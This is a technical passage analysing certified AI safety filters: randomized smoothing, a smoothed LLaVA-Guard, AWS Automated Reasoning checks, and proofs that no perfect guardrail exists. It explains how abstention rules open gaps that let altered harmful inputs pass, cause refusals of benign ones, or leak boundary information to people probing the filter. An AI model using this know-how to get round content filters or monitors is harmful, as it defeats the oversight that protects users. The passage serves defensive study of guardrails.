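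$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half until the centre reaches the boundary, at distance $R$. In the example, $A$ still gets at least 75% of the votes after a shift of 0.3. Any other $f$ that also gives $A$ 90% of the votes before the shift keeps at least as many.

With more than two classes, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$, where $p_B$ is the runner-up's share. Cohen et al. also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these two shares alone. Lecuyer et al. and Li et al. had earlier proved smaller radii for the same method.

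For a particular network, though, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true robust radius. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed label is the same everywhere, yet the formula gives it a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

### PREDICT and CERTIFY

Cohen and colleagues wrote two procedures. PREDICT finds the label, and CERTIFY finds the label and a radius.

PREDICT makes $n$ noisy copies of the input, classifies each and counts the votes. For the two classes with the most votes, it calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if both classes were equally likely. If that probability is at most a chosen error level $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains.

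If an image filter labels 66 of 100 noisy copies harmful and 34 benign, the p-value is 0.0018, because a fair coin thrown 100 times gives a split at least that lopsided about 18 times in 10,000. This is above $\alpha = 0.001$, so PREDICT abstains. At 67 to 33 the p-value is 0.0009, so PREDICT returns "harmful". The test counts lopsided splits in both directions because the leading label is known only after the filter has labeled the copies.

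PREDICT returns a label other than $g$'s with probability at most $\alpha$. This guarantee, like a certificate, doesn't ensure that $g$'s label is correct.

CERTIFY first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most common class as its guess. It then classifies a fresh set of copies, 100,000 in the main experiments, and counts how many are assigned the guessed class. From this count it calculates a lower bound on $p_A$, using the same kind of binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used for error rates. If the bound is above one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

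Suppose the noise is 1.0, the guess is "harmful", and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree. The lower bound on the true share is 98.9%, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)$ is 2.29, so the radius is 2.29. CERTIFY has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which the label of $g$ can change.

The number of copies limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 99.993% and the radius is about $3.8\,\sigma$. A radius of $4\,\sigma$ would need about 220,000 copies that all agree, and $5\,\sigma$ would need about 24 million. Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while PREDICT with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

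### Abstentions that more computing removes

PREDICT abstains when the vote is too close for the number of copies. If the network votes harmful on 60% of all possible copies of an image, PREDICT abstains about 91% of the time with 100 copies, because it needs at least 67 votes for one label. With the same image and network but 1,000 copies, it needs at least 553 votes and abstains about once in a thousand runs.

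CERTIFY can also abstain because its first guess was wrong. If the true split is 51 to 49, the guess from 100 copies picks the wrong class about 42% of the time. The guessed class then gets less than half of the votes in the second step, so CERTIFY abstains however many copies that step uses. A larger first sample makes a wrong guess less likely.

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet with noise of 0.25. The last column below follows from the others.

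| Noisy copies | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 30% |

Using a hundred times as many copies removed 11 of the 12 points of abstention, of which four became right answers and seven became wrong ones. Most abstentions fell on images that $g$ gets wrong, so the version with fewer copies works as a crude selective classifier, with lower coverage and lower selective risk. An operator who uses more computing to reduce abstentions should expect more errors along with the extra answers.

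Sampling more noisy copies does not make PREDICT abstain on ambiguous content. Annotators may disagree about whether a joke is harassment while $f$ labels 9,990 of 10,000 noisy copies "benign", and PREDICT then returns "benign" instead of abstaining. The share of votes measures how stable the label of $f$ is under noise, not the probability of harm in Chow's rule. An operator who wants the filter to abstain on disputed content needs another signal, such as the disagreement between a strict and a loose model that the Qwen Team used.

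### How certified accuracy counts abstentions

The standard metric is certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the right class with a radius of at least $r$. An abstention counts as a failure, as in the intention-to-diagnose analysis of medical tests. The 2019 ImageNet results were as follows.

| Radius | Noise | Certified accuracy | Accuracy at radius 0 |
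|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

(For a radius of 2.0, the main table in the paper gives noise of 0.50 and an accuracy of 57%. That must be a slip, since 100,000 copies with noise of 0.50 cannot certify a radius above 1.9. The appendix gives noise of 1.00.)

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. The figures come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four points either way. At the time, smoothing was the only certified method that worked on full-size ImageNet images.

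Better training later raised certified accuracy. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) compared the original network with one that Salman and colleagues had trained on deliberately altered images. With noise of 0.25 and a radius of 0.6, certified accuracy was 48.6% for the original network and 55.6% for the newer one.

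Counting abstentions as failures is cautious for unaltered images, but the score does not measure what happens to altered copies. CERTIFY shows that $g$ gives every copy within the radius the same label, while a deployed filter returns the result of PREDICT, which may abstain on such a copy. Whether the certificate still protects anyone then depends on the rule for handling abstentions.

### Which handling rule keeps the certificate

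Suppose CERTIFY has labelled a harmful image "harmful" with a radius of 2.29, and someone submits an altered copy within that distance. The certificate means that $g$ labels the copy harmful too. PREDICT returns a label different from $g$'s with probability at most $\alpha$, so it calls the copy benign at most once in a thousand submissions on average.

If the system blocks abstentions, only the answer "benign" lets the copy through. The copy therefore passes with a probability of at most 0.1%, wherever it lies within the radius. (The certificate itself may be wrong, also with a probability of at most 0.1%.)

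If the system lets inputs through when PREDICT abstains, the copy passes whenever PREDICT returns "benign" or abstains. Near the edge of the radius, the harmful share of the votes can be barely above one half. PREDICT then abstains almost every time, so the copy may pass with a probability of up to 99.9%. The certificate still holds, because $g$ still labels the copy harmful, but the system no longer acts on that label. Cohen and colleagues note this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the leading class keeps a safe margin.

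It is easy to calculate that smaller radius for two classes. To get an answer 99.9% of the time, the leading class needs a share of votes well above one half, and how far above depends on the number of copies. For the image with a radius of 2.29:

| Copies that PREDICT uses | Votes needed for an answer | Share needed for an answer 99.9% of the time | Distance up to which that share is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
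| 100 | 67 | 80% | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 553 | 60% | 2.04 |
| 10,000 | 5,166 | 53% | 2.21 |

A system that lets inputs through when it abstains therefore keeps some protection, but with 100 copies the protected distance shrinks by more than a third. The published radius is correct for such a system only if the developers recalculated it in this way.

The two rules swap roles for benign content. If CERTIFY labels an image benign, PREDICT will label an altered copy within the radius "harmful" in at most one run in a thousand. A system that passes abstentions will therefore almost never block such a copy, but one that blocks abstentions may refuse a copy near the edge of the radius nearly every time, because PREDICT can abstain on it. Anyone who can alter material before it reaches the filter, such as a picture on a web page that an agent reads, could cause refusals this way.

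The table gives the worst case for copies within the radius. As before, the reviewer stops 90% of harmful items and blocks 5% of benign ones. The figures assume that the reviewer is no less accurate on altered copies.

| Handling rule | Altered copy of a certified harmful image passes | Altered copy of a certified benign image is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block | at most 0.1% | up to 99.9% |
| Pass | up to 99.9% | at most 0.1% |
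| Escalate | up to about 10% | up to about 5% |

If the filter escalates an input, the decision depends on the skill of the next decider and no longer has a mathematical guarantee, unless that decider is a second network with its own certificates. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false block, blocking is the natural choice, but someone may exploit it to cause refusals.

The 0.1% bound applies to each submission separately. Over a thousand submissions near the edge of the radius, it only limits the chance of at least one pass to 63%. A stricter error level lowers that limit. With 1,000 copies, an $\alpha$ of one in a million raises the number of votes needed from 553 to 578, so the filter abstains a little more often and, under the block rule, refuses a few more submissions.

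So far the guarantee covers only harmful images for which CERTIFY would have returned a radius, and the filter can't identify these because it doesn't have the original. An operator can avoid this problem by running CERTIFY on each incoming item and passing only those it labels benign with a radius of at least $r$. If a passed item were an altered copy, within $r$, of an image that $g$ labels harmful, its certificate would be false, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee then covers every harmful image that $g$ recognises, up to distance $r$.

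This rule blocks every item that lacks a certificate, so its false-block rate is one minus the certified accuracy on benign items. If a filter had a certified accuracy of 49% on benign pictures, as the classifier had on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, it would block about half of them. Telling harmful from benign is probably easier than choosing among a thousand categories, but the filter would still block many benign items, and each item would take minutes of computing instead of a fraction of a second.

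### Letting each noisy copy abstain

In the original method, $f$ has to pick a class for every noisy copy, even when it is very unsure. Däubener and colleagues gave $f$ a reject option, so a copy counts as a vote for "uncertain" if the uncertainty of $f$ on it is above a threshold. They measured uncertainty by entropy and set the threshold so that accuracy on a validation set fell by at most one percentage point. "Uncertain" can win the vote like any other class, and the smoothed classifier then abstains because $f$ was uncertain about the copies, not because there were too few of them.

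They derive two radii. Within the smaller one, the label stays the same and the classifier stays confident. Within the larger one, the classifier either keeps its label or becomes uncertain, but never switches confidently to another class. With $p_u$ for the share of uncertain votes,

$$R_{\text{same}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\max(p_B, p_u))\right),$$

$$R_{\text{no switch}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A + p_u) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

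Suppose 80% of the copies vote harmful, 15% uncertain and 5% benign, with noise of 1.0. The smaller radius is then 0.94 and the larger is 1.64. For a harmful image, the larger radius applies if the system blocks images it abstains on, and the smaller applies if it passes them. For a benign image, the reverse is true. Which radius a developer should publish therefore depends on how the system handles abstentions.

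In tests on CIFAR-10, the choice made a large difference for one network and almost none for others. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.8 with noise of 0.25.

| Network | Label stays and is confident | Ordinary smoothing | Label never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Cohen and colleagues | 21.56% | 21.67% | 21.89% |
| Network trained to lose confidence on altered images | 14.00% | 23.67% | 24.44% |

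The network in the bottom row learned to become unsure as an image moves towards a deliberately altered version, a desirable property in a filter that blocks any input it abstains on. It gains less than a point from the reject option if abstentions count as safe, and loses almost ten points if they don't. On ImageNet, the three figures were within about a point of each other.

Däubener and colleagues warn that a classifier that is uncertain about everything has the largest possible "no switch" radius but no accuracy. An operator who blocks items on which the classifier abstains should therefore look at both the radius for harmful items and the number of benign items refused.

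A confidence option can even increase the smaller radius. If a vote of 90 to 10 becomes 89 for the leader, 5 for the runner-up and 6 uncertain, the radius rises from 1.28 to 1.39, because the second-largest share of the votes is now 6% instead of 10%. This happens when more of the uncertain votes come from the runner-up than from the leader.

### A certified filter for text and images together

Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so smoothing for text randomly replaces or masks some of the words. A filter that reads text and images together needs both kinds of noise. A caption and a picture may each be harmless while the pair is not, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a certificate for such pairs.

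They smoothed LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a text and an image "Safe" or "Unsafe" under a written policy. To make each noisy copy, they add Gaussian noise to the image, which a second model then partly removes, and randomly replace some of the tokens at the end of the text, where an attacker would add a string. The certificate covers an attacker who appends up to $d$ tokens and also changes the image by up to a distance $\epsilon$. Certifying the text and the image separately isn't enough, because each change reduces the guaranteed share of "Unsafe" votes, and two changes that are harmless separately may together push it below the limit.

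Delattre and colleagues certify only "Unsafe" labels, the ones whose certification limits misses. Instead of taking a majority vote, their smoothed filter labels an item unsafe if a noisy copy has more than a 0.0046% chance (about 1 in 22,000) of being labeled "Unsafe". With the 10,000 copies they use and a 1% error level, four "Unsafe" votes are enough to establish that an unaltered item is above this threshold.

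The threshold has a large effect on the radius. For a change to the image alone, the radius is $\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right)$, where $p$ is the "Unsafe" share and $\tau$ the threshold. If the copies split evenly and the noise is 1.0, a majority vote gives a radius of 0, while $\tau = 0.0046\%$ gives a radius of 3.9. Delattre and colleagues call the threshold conservative, which is true in the sense that slight evidence of harm is enough to flag an item. But it also makes certificates for "Unsafe" much easier to obtain and benign items more likely to be flagged.

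The filter's effect on benign items is hard to tell. The main test set has 400 pairs from Hateful Memes and includes only pairs that LLaVA-Guard already labels unsafe, so the results give no false-block rate. The filter also can't certify any item as "Safe" with 10,000 copies. Even if none of the copies is labeled "Unsafe", the upper bound on the share labeled "Unsafe" is 0.046%, ten times the threshold. An operator who passed only items certified "Safe" would therefore block everything.

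The results treat uncertified items in more than one way, and certified accuracy counts them as failures. With up to three appended tokens and an image change of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at noise of 0.5 and 36% at noise of 1.0. With five or more tokens, the method could certify almost nothing.

Delattre and colleagues report that their certificate covers 3.07 appended tokens on average, and an image change of 3.76 together with one appended token. These averages include only the roughly 100 items on which at least one of the methods they compared gave a certificate, which is the same choice as leaving abstentions out of an error rate. If those items came from the full set of 400 and the other 300 count as zero, the average text budget falls to about 0.8 tokens.

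A further experiment varies how often the noise replaces an appended token, with image noise of 1.0.

| Chance of replacing each appended token | Items with a certificate | Average number of tokens covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 2.29 |
| 25% | 71% | 3.07 |
| 50% | 59% | 4.00 |
| 100% | 41% | 8.00 |

A higher replacement rate protects against longer strings but leaves more items without a certificate, so the rate works like a threshold on a risk–coverage curve. The exact percentages are all multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests a small sample.

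The paper also compares the method with one that keeps a random part of the text and image and discards the rest. That method certified none of 100 items, which Delattre and colleagues attribute to losing the link between picture and words. But when it kept half of each input, the average "Unsafe" share was 12%, thousands of times the threshold of 0.0046%. With an average that high, the items could not all have fallen below that threshold, so the comparison must have used a much higher one, probably one half. The result might have been different if both methods had been held to the same threshold.

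To test the certificates, Delattre and colleagues searched for altered inputs that raise the "Safe" share, using 20 examples. At the certified limits, they reached about 74% "Safe", far below the 99.995% needed to break a certificate. Under a majority vote, an item with a 74% share would have passed. The protection comes largely from the low threshold, and its usefulness depends on how many ordinary items stay below that threshold.

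The same system handles ambiguous content differently, because its policy prompt tells LLaVA-Guard to answer "Safe" if the intent is unclear. This makes ambiguous content more likely to pass, but noise in the votes has the opposite effect, since a few "Unsafe" answers among thousands are enough to flag an item. Whether a disputed meme is flagged depends on how consistently the model treats it as unclear.

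Certification is also slow. Computing the full set of joint certificates took about 500 seconds per item on a fast graphics processor, and a reduced version took 44 seconds but covered less. When noise replaced a quarter of the tokens across the whole text, instead of only at its end, accuracy fell to about a third because the noise destroyed the meaning of the request.

### When an abstention gives something away

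Jin and colleagues use the same vote to protect privacy. If every record within a distance $R$ gets the same label, someone who sees the label can't tell which of those records produced it. They prove that an observer guessing between the certified record and a neighbour is right with probability at most $\frac12 + \frac{\alpha}{2}$, or 50.5% at their $\alpha$ of 0.01.

On the insurance records, raising the noise from 0.1 to 1.0 with 5,000 copies increased the median radius from 4.97 to 14.06 and lowered accuracy from 99.86% to 84.21%. With 1,000 copies, accuracy at the strongest noise was 81.95%, so the extra copies improved accuracy as well as reducing abstentions.

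The proof assumes that the system releases the label of $g$. If it can also release an abstention, the guarantee has the same gap as a filter that passes abstentions. The certified record may almost never cause an abstention, while a neighbour near the edge of the radius almost always does. An observer who sees an abstention would then know which of the two records caused it. Releasing the leading class instead of abstaining reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. In the worst case, the neighbour gets the other label half the time, and the observer guesses right 75% of the time.

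The same leak matters for a safety filter because people probe filters to find their limits. If an operator blocks abstentions and shows the same refusal message as for a harmful label, a certified harmful image and its altered copies all get the same response, except for the rare error. If abstentions pass, or if the user sees that an item went to review, the person probing can learn from each abstention that the item is close to the boundary. Jin and colleagues measured how much such signals help an attacker who reconstructs a typical face from the way a face classifier's labels change under small alterations. Smoothing the labels reduced the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%.

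## Filters built on logical solvers that return neither valid nor invalid

A filter built on a logical solver tries to prove that a statement is right by checking whether it follows from a policy written as logical rules. Randomized smoothing proves only that a filter's label is stable, so the label can still be wrong. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a solver-based filter called Automated Reasoning checks as part of the guardrails for its AI platform, Bedrock. It checks a chatbot's answers to questions about topics such as refunds or parental leave. Here, wrong answers count as the harmful items and correct answers as the benign ones. The service can return seven results, five of which are neither "valid" nor "invalid".

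### From a policy document to a proof

The developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives an example rule that makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave once they have worked for more than 12 months. Its variables are whether the employee is full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they are eligible.

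*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software extracts rules from a document. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each one into logical statements. If a statement is malformed, the software sends it back to the model with the error. It then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, which is a lot to check by hand, so the software also flags contradictory rules and generates test cases.

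Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has worked full-time for 18 months, and it replies that she can take parental leave. Language models translate the exchange into premises (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). An SMT solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, or proves that there are none. The solver then looks for a case in which the policy's rules and the premises hold but the claim is false. No such case exists, so the claim follows from the policy and the premises.

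The proof applies only to the translation into logic. AWS tells developers that the solver's step is mathematically sound but that the translation may contain errors because language models produce it. The proof also doesn't cover anything the policy has no variable for. In AWS's example, a student says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the result may be "valid".

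### Seven results

The solver also searches for a case in which the claim is true. Together, the two searches distinguish the first four results in the table. The solver gives no answer for the other three. The advice comes from the concepts page and AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*.

| Result | When the service returns it | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Under the rules and premises, the claim must be true | Serve the answer |
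| Invalid | Under the rules and premises, the claim must be false | Rewrite the answer, and block it if several rewrites fail |
| Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or serve the answer with a caveat |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules or each other | Ask the user to clarify, then check the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The language models disagree about what the text means | Ask the user to clarify |
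| No translations | The text matches none of the policy's variables | Serve the answer without this check, or use other filters |
| Too complex | The text or the logic exceeds the service's limits | Split the text, or tell the user that the service could not verify the answer |

"Impossible" needs its own result because a solver can prove any claim from a contradiction. Correct answers can also get this result. Bayless and colleagues translated an airline's policy that refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. The policy lists exceptions elsewhere in the document, but the translated rule lacked them. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who was denied boarding could have a refund, the service returned "impossible".

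"Satisfiable" is a borderline abstention, because the solver has successfully proved that the answer depends on an unstated fact. In one example, a park charges seniors less in the low season and sells credits at a discount. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. Without credits the visit costs $35.75, and two Claude models judged the chatbot's answer valid. But a senior who buys $15 of credits for $9 pays $35.34 in total. The service returned "satisfiable" and gave both cases, with and without credits.

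### The service never blocks

Automated Reasoning checks only detect problems. They return findings, and the developer's application decides whether to serve the answer, rewrite it or block it.

AWS mainly recommends a rewriting loop, in which the application sends the answer and the findings back to the language model and checks the new version, usually two to five times. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues report that 83% of invalid answers became valid within five rounds, as did 69% of satisfiable answers, 40% of those with no translation, 25% of ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. Rewriting helps least with ambiguous and impossible results because the fault is often in the rules rather than the answer.

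AWS gives two different instructions for an answer that stays invalid. In its table of actions, it tells developers to block the answer and return a fallback message. In its instructions for the loop, it also allows them to return the best version with a warning, which lets a wrong answer through.

Serving answers with no translation makes sense if someone asks an HR chatbot about the weather. But AWS also tells developers on its concepts page to treat untranslated content as a warning signal, and its sample code for combining several findings ranks "no translations" as better than "valid". An answer with one proven sentence and one sentence outside the policy's vocabulary is therefore rated valid overall.

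An answer can go unchecked by accident if a developer calls a model through Bedrock without marking the text to be checked. The request succeeds without an error, but the service skips the check. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero, much like the error field in Microsoft's content filter.

### Three translations that have to agree

To catch translation errors, three language models translate each exchange separately. Translations that look different can mean the same thing, so the service compares them with the solver. For each pair of premises and claim, the confidence score is the share of the three translations that logically imply that the claim follows from the premises. A translation that contradicts the premises doesn't count, since it would imply that any claim follows from them.

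If two models translate the park answer as "cannot enter" and the third as "can enter", the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3. The paper's default threshold is 3/3, so the service returns "translation ambiguous". With a threshold of 2/3, the solver would check the majority reading, but the service would still add an "ambiguous" finding for the other. AWS advises developers to take the worst finding as the overall result, and ambiguity ranks worst. An application that follows this advice would therefore get no verdict at either threshold.

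Some earlier systems compare the solver's verdicts instead of the translations. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) shows that this is weaker because the solver can return the same verdict for formulas with different meanings, such as when a translator turns "greater than" into "less than". Agreement between translations is better evidence but not proof, because three models can misread the same pronoun in the same way. They also rely on the same extracted rules, so a wrong rule affects all three.

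### Soundness and recall

Bayless and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. They made wrong answers from correct ones by dropping a condition, reversing the answer or merging contradictory conditions. The later version checks 377 correct answers and 186 wrong ones three times each, for 1,689 decisions, using extracted rules that nobody had vetted.

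The main measure is soundness, which here means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The target is 99%. Recall is the share of correct answers that the service approves.

| Agreement required | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one translation) | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
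| 3 of 3 | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

The 2025 version, with a slightly smaller set, reported 99.2% soundness and 15.6% recall at the strictest setting.

A filter that abstains can score 100% on soundness by approving nothing, which is why the paper reports recall as well. Soundness, like selective risk, also looks good for a filter that approves everything if wrong answers are rare.

Requiring agreement raised soundness mainly by approving fewer answers. With one translation, the service approved 344 answers, 27 of them wrong. With full agreement, it approved 179, 10 of them wrong. Dropping the other 165 at random would have left about 14 wrong approvals and a soundness of 99.2%. In the 2025 test, agreement left 13 wrong approvals, while dropping approvals at random would have left about 11. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so there is little evidence that translations disagree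 more often on wrong approvals than on correct ones.

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the paper, the measure near 99% is soundness. Ordinary accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is 42.4%, and the service detects 14.9% of correct responses.

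Several hours of human work vetting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from 2 to 0. The test had only 18 wrong answers, though, so the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%. About two thirds of the test items had also been available during the vetting.

### Counting "no verdict" as a block and as a pass

The published figures count every result except "valid" as a refusal to approve. On that basis, the miss rate is 10/558 (1.8%) and the false-block rate is 962/1,131 (85.1%). An application that served only answers found valid would let through few incorrect answers but withhold about six in seven correct ones.

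If the application instead serves everything except "invalid" answers, the paper's counts give only bounds, because they don't separate "invalid" from the other results. The miss rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 100%, and the false-block rate anywhere from 0% to 85.1%. The makeup of the test set gives a better idea of the danger. Of its 558 wrong answers, 336 contradict the policy, 168 have a missing condition, 12 have contradictory conditions and 42 concern questions the document can't answer. A perfect checker would return "invalid" only for the 336, so an application that served the rest would let through 222 wrong answers, for a miss rate of 40% and a soundness of 86.9%.

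Even a narrower exception would push soundness below the target. If the service recognised all 42 unanswerable cases as having no translation, and the application served them, as AWS suggests, the application would serve 52 wrong answers instead of 10, and soundness would fall to 96.9%.

An and colleagues describe low recall as causing more deferrals rather than more failures, since an application can pass unapproved answers to a customer support agent. The agent would receive 89% of all answers. If the agent stops 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones, like the reviewer in earlier examples, the miss rate is 11.6% and the false-block rate is 4.3%. The agent accounts for almost all the misses, so the filter's 99.4% is a poor measure of the safety of the whole system.

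The same way of counting makes other systems look better too. LINC, a research system that also translates text into logic, reached 99.9% soundness in the test, but it gave no verdict on 696 of the 1,689 decisions, which the paper counts as not approved. If these failures were spread evenly over correct and wrong answers and the system approved them, about 230 more wrong answers would get through and soundness would be about 86%.

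*Prove What You Can* (2026) splits a model's reasoning into steps and tries to prove each one. It leaves out any step it can't translate into logic or prove, without counting that step against the answer, so a failed proof neither blocks the answer nor passes it. The share of proven steps determines whether the answer is labeled fully, partially or not validated, and this label predicts how reliable the answer is. That works for a system that needs a confidence score, but an operator who has to serve or withhold each answer still needs a rule for the partially validated ones.

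### Checking a whole region before deployment

Automated Reasoning checks judge one answer at a time while the chatbot is running. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried to prove before deployment that a guardrail classifier flags every input in a region of harmful content.

They trained three classifiers, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a prompt into a list of numbers, $x$, and computes a score from a weighted sum of them, $w^\top x + b$. Kezins and colleagues collected these lists for 10,000 toxic prompts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each number. The lowest weighted sum anywhere in the box is

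$$z_{\min}=\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i)+b .$$

If the score at that worst corner is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. Otherwise the box contains a counterexample. The test therefore never abstains.

For all three classifiers, every configuration of boxes contained a counterexample. A counterexample may not correspond to any text, because a box also encloses empty space. But some of the toxic prompts used to draw the boxes scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below any threshold, so at least some failures are real. These low scores also made the result predictable, since a box around a set of prompts fails if the classifier misses any of them.

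Kezins and colleagues therefore added a probabilistic certificate. They modelled the harmful prompts as a mixture of Gaussian distributions and calculated the share of the mixture that scores above the threshold, which they call coverage. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

This coverage is not the share of items answered. All three classifiers answer every prompt, so in the selective-classification sense their coverage is 100%. The 55% for BERT is an estimated detection rate, and the other 45% are predicted misses, not abstentions. (AWS uses the word in yet another way, for how much of the source document the extracted rules represent.)

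The table compares the certificates with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test prompts. The strict threshold is the highest that still flags all 100 toxic prompts. For Llama, it equals the balanced threshold.

| Classifier and threshold | Certified "coverage" | Toxic test prompts flagged | Harmless test prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, strict | 100% | 100% | 59% |
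| GPT-2, balanced | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, strict | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama, balanced and strict | 80% | 100% | 3% |

BERT reaches full "coverage" only by blocking 59% of harmless prompts, and the certificate doesn't show this because it applies only to harmful content. BERT also flagged 86% of the toxic test prompts, far more than the 55% estimated with a bell-shaped model of its data, which suggests that the model fits badly. The certificates apply only to the last layer of each classifier and only to toxicity, not to other kinds of harm.

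### Policies that no algorithm can decide

Better translation and better classifiers would reduce these errors, but for some policies no guard can avoid them all. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as an algorithm that blocks or passes each output, and assume that the language model can produce any finite string. A guard that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one then exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output is forbidden. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that do something harmful when run is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do.

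A perfect guard is itself an algorithm that decides the policy, which proves one direction. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong on infinitely many outputs, because correcting a finite list of mistakes would produce a perfect guard. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs, and one that passes everything permitted must pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

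The guards in the theorem cannot abstain, but the result extends to filters that can. Suppose a policy is undecidable, and a filter always finishes and is never wrong when it answers, as with a filter that always abstains. If the system blocks every abstention, the filter and this rule together form a guard that blocks everything forbidden. By the theorem, that guard also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, all of which must be abstentions. If the system instead passes every abstention, the same reasoning shows that infinitely many forbidden outputs get through. Abstaining can therefore remove all of the filter's own errors, but the filter will always abstain on infinitely many permitted outputs and infinitely many forbidden ones. Sending these outputs to another algorithm doesn't avoid the limit, because the two algorithms together form one guard, but the theorem doesn't cover human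 reviewers.

The theorem implies nothing about how often errors or abstentions occur. A filter could abstain on infinitely many outputs, none of which are ever produced. If outputs have a maximum length, a table listing the right verdict for each one would in principle be a perfect guard, but it would be too large to build.

Bedrock can run into a related limit, because its rules may multiply whole-number variables. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every equation with such products, whether it has a whole-number solution. Any solver must therefore leave some possible checks without a verdict. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* lists non-linear arithmetic as a common cause of results that are too complex. This limit probably explains few of the 962 correct answers that the service failed to approve, since ordinary rules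 about benefits need little such arithmetic. Translation errors and missing rules are more likely causes.

Actions are easier to control than text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it checks each action before it happens and can stop it. The monitor only has to recognise a forbidden action when a program attempts it, without predicting what the program will do.

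## Sending undecided cases to a second model

Human reviewers are slow, and privacy terms may forbid them to read the traffic, so many systems send doubtful items to a second model instead. Adding a second model can break the guarantee of a certified filter, and it does not catch harmful items that the first model confidently passes.

### A certified network paired with an accurate one

Certified networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs than ordinary networks do. *Certify or Predict* (Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev, 2021) therefore combines the two, using a selector to send each input either to a small certified network or to a more accurate uncertified one, the core network. Any existing network can serve as the core without retraining. On CIFAR-10, the system's natural accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered images, was 90.1%. For 27.5% of images, its label was correct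 and provably would not change if each colour value shifted by up to 2/255. Earlier certified methods had much lower natural accuracy when they certified a similar share of images.

The selector needs a certificate too. Suppose the certified network labels a harmful picture "harmful" with a certified radius of 2.0, but the selector's choice of that network is certified only up to a distance of 0.5. An attacker who alters the picture by 0.8 may cause the selector to send it to the core network, which may label it benign. The certified network's guarantee still holds, but that network no longer decides the label. Up to a distance of 0.5, every altered copy reaches the certified network and gets the label "harmful". The certified radius of the whole system is therefore the smaller of the two radii, here 0.5.

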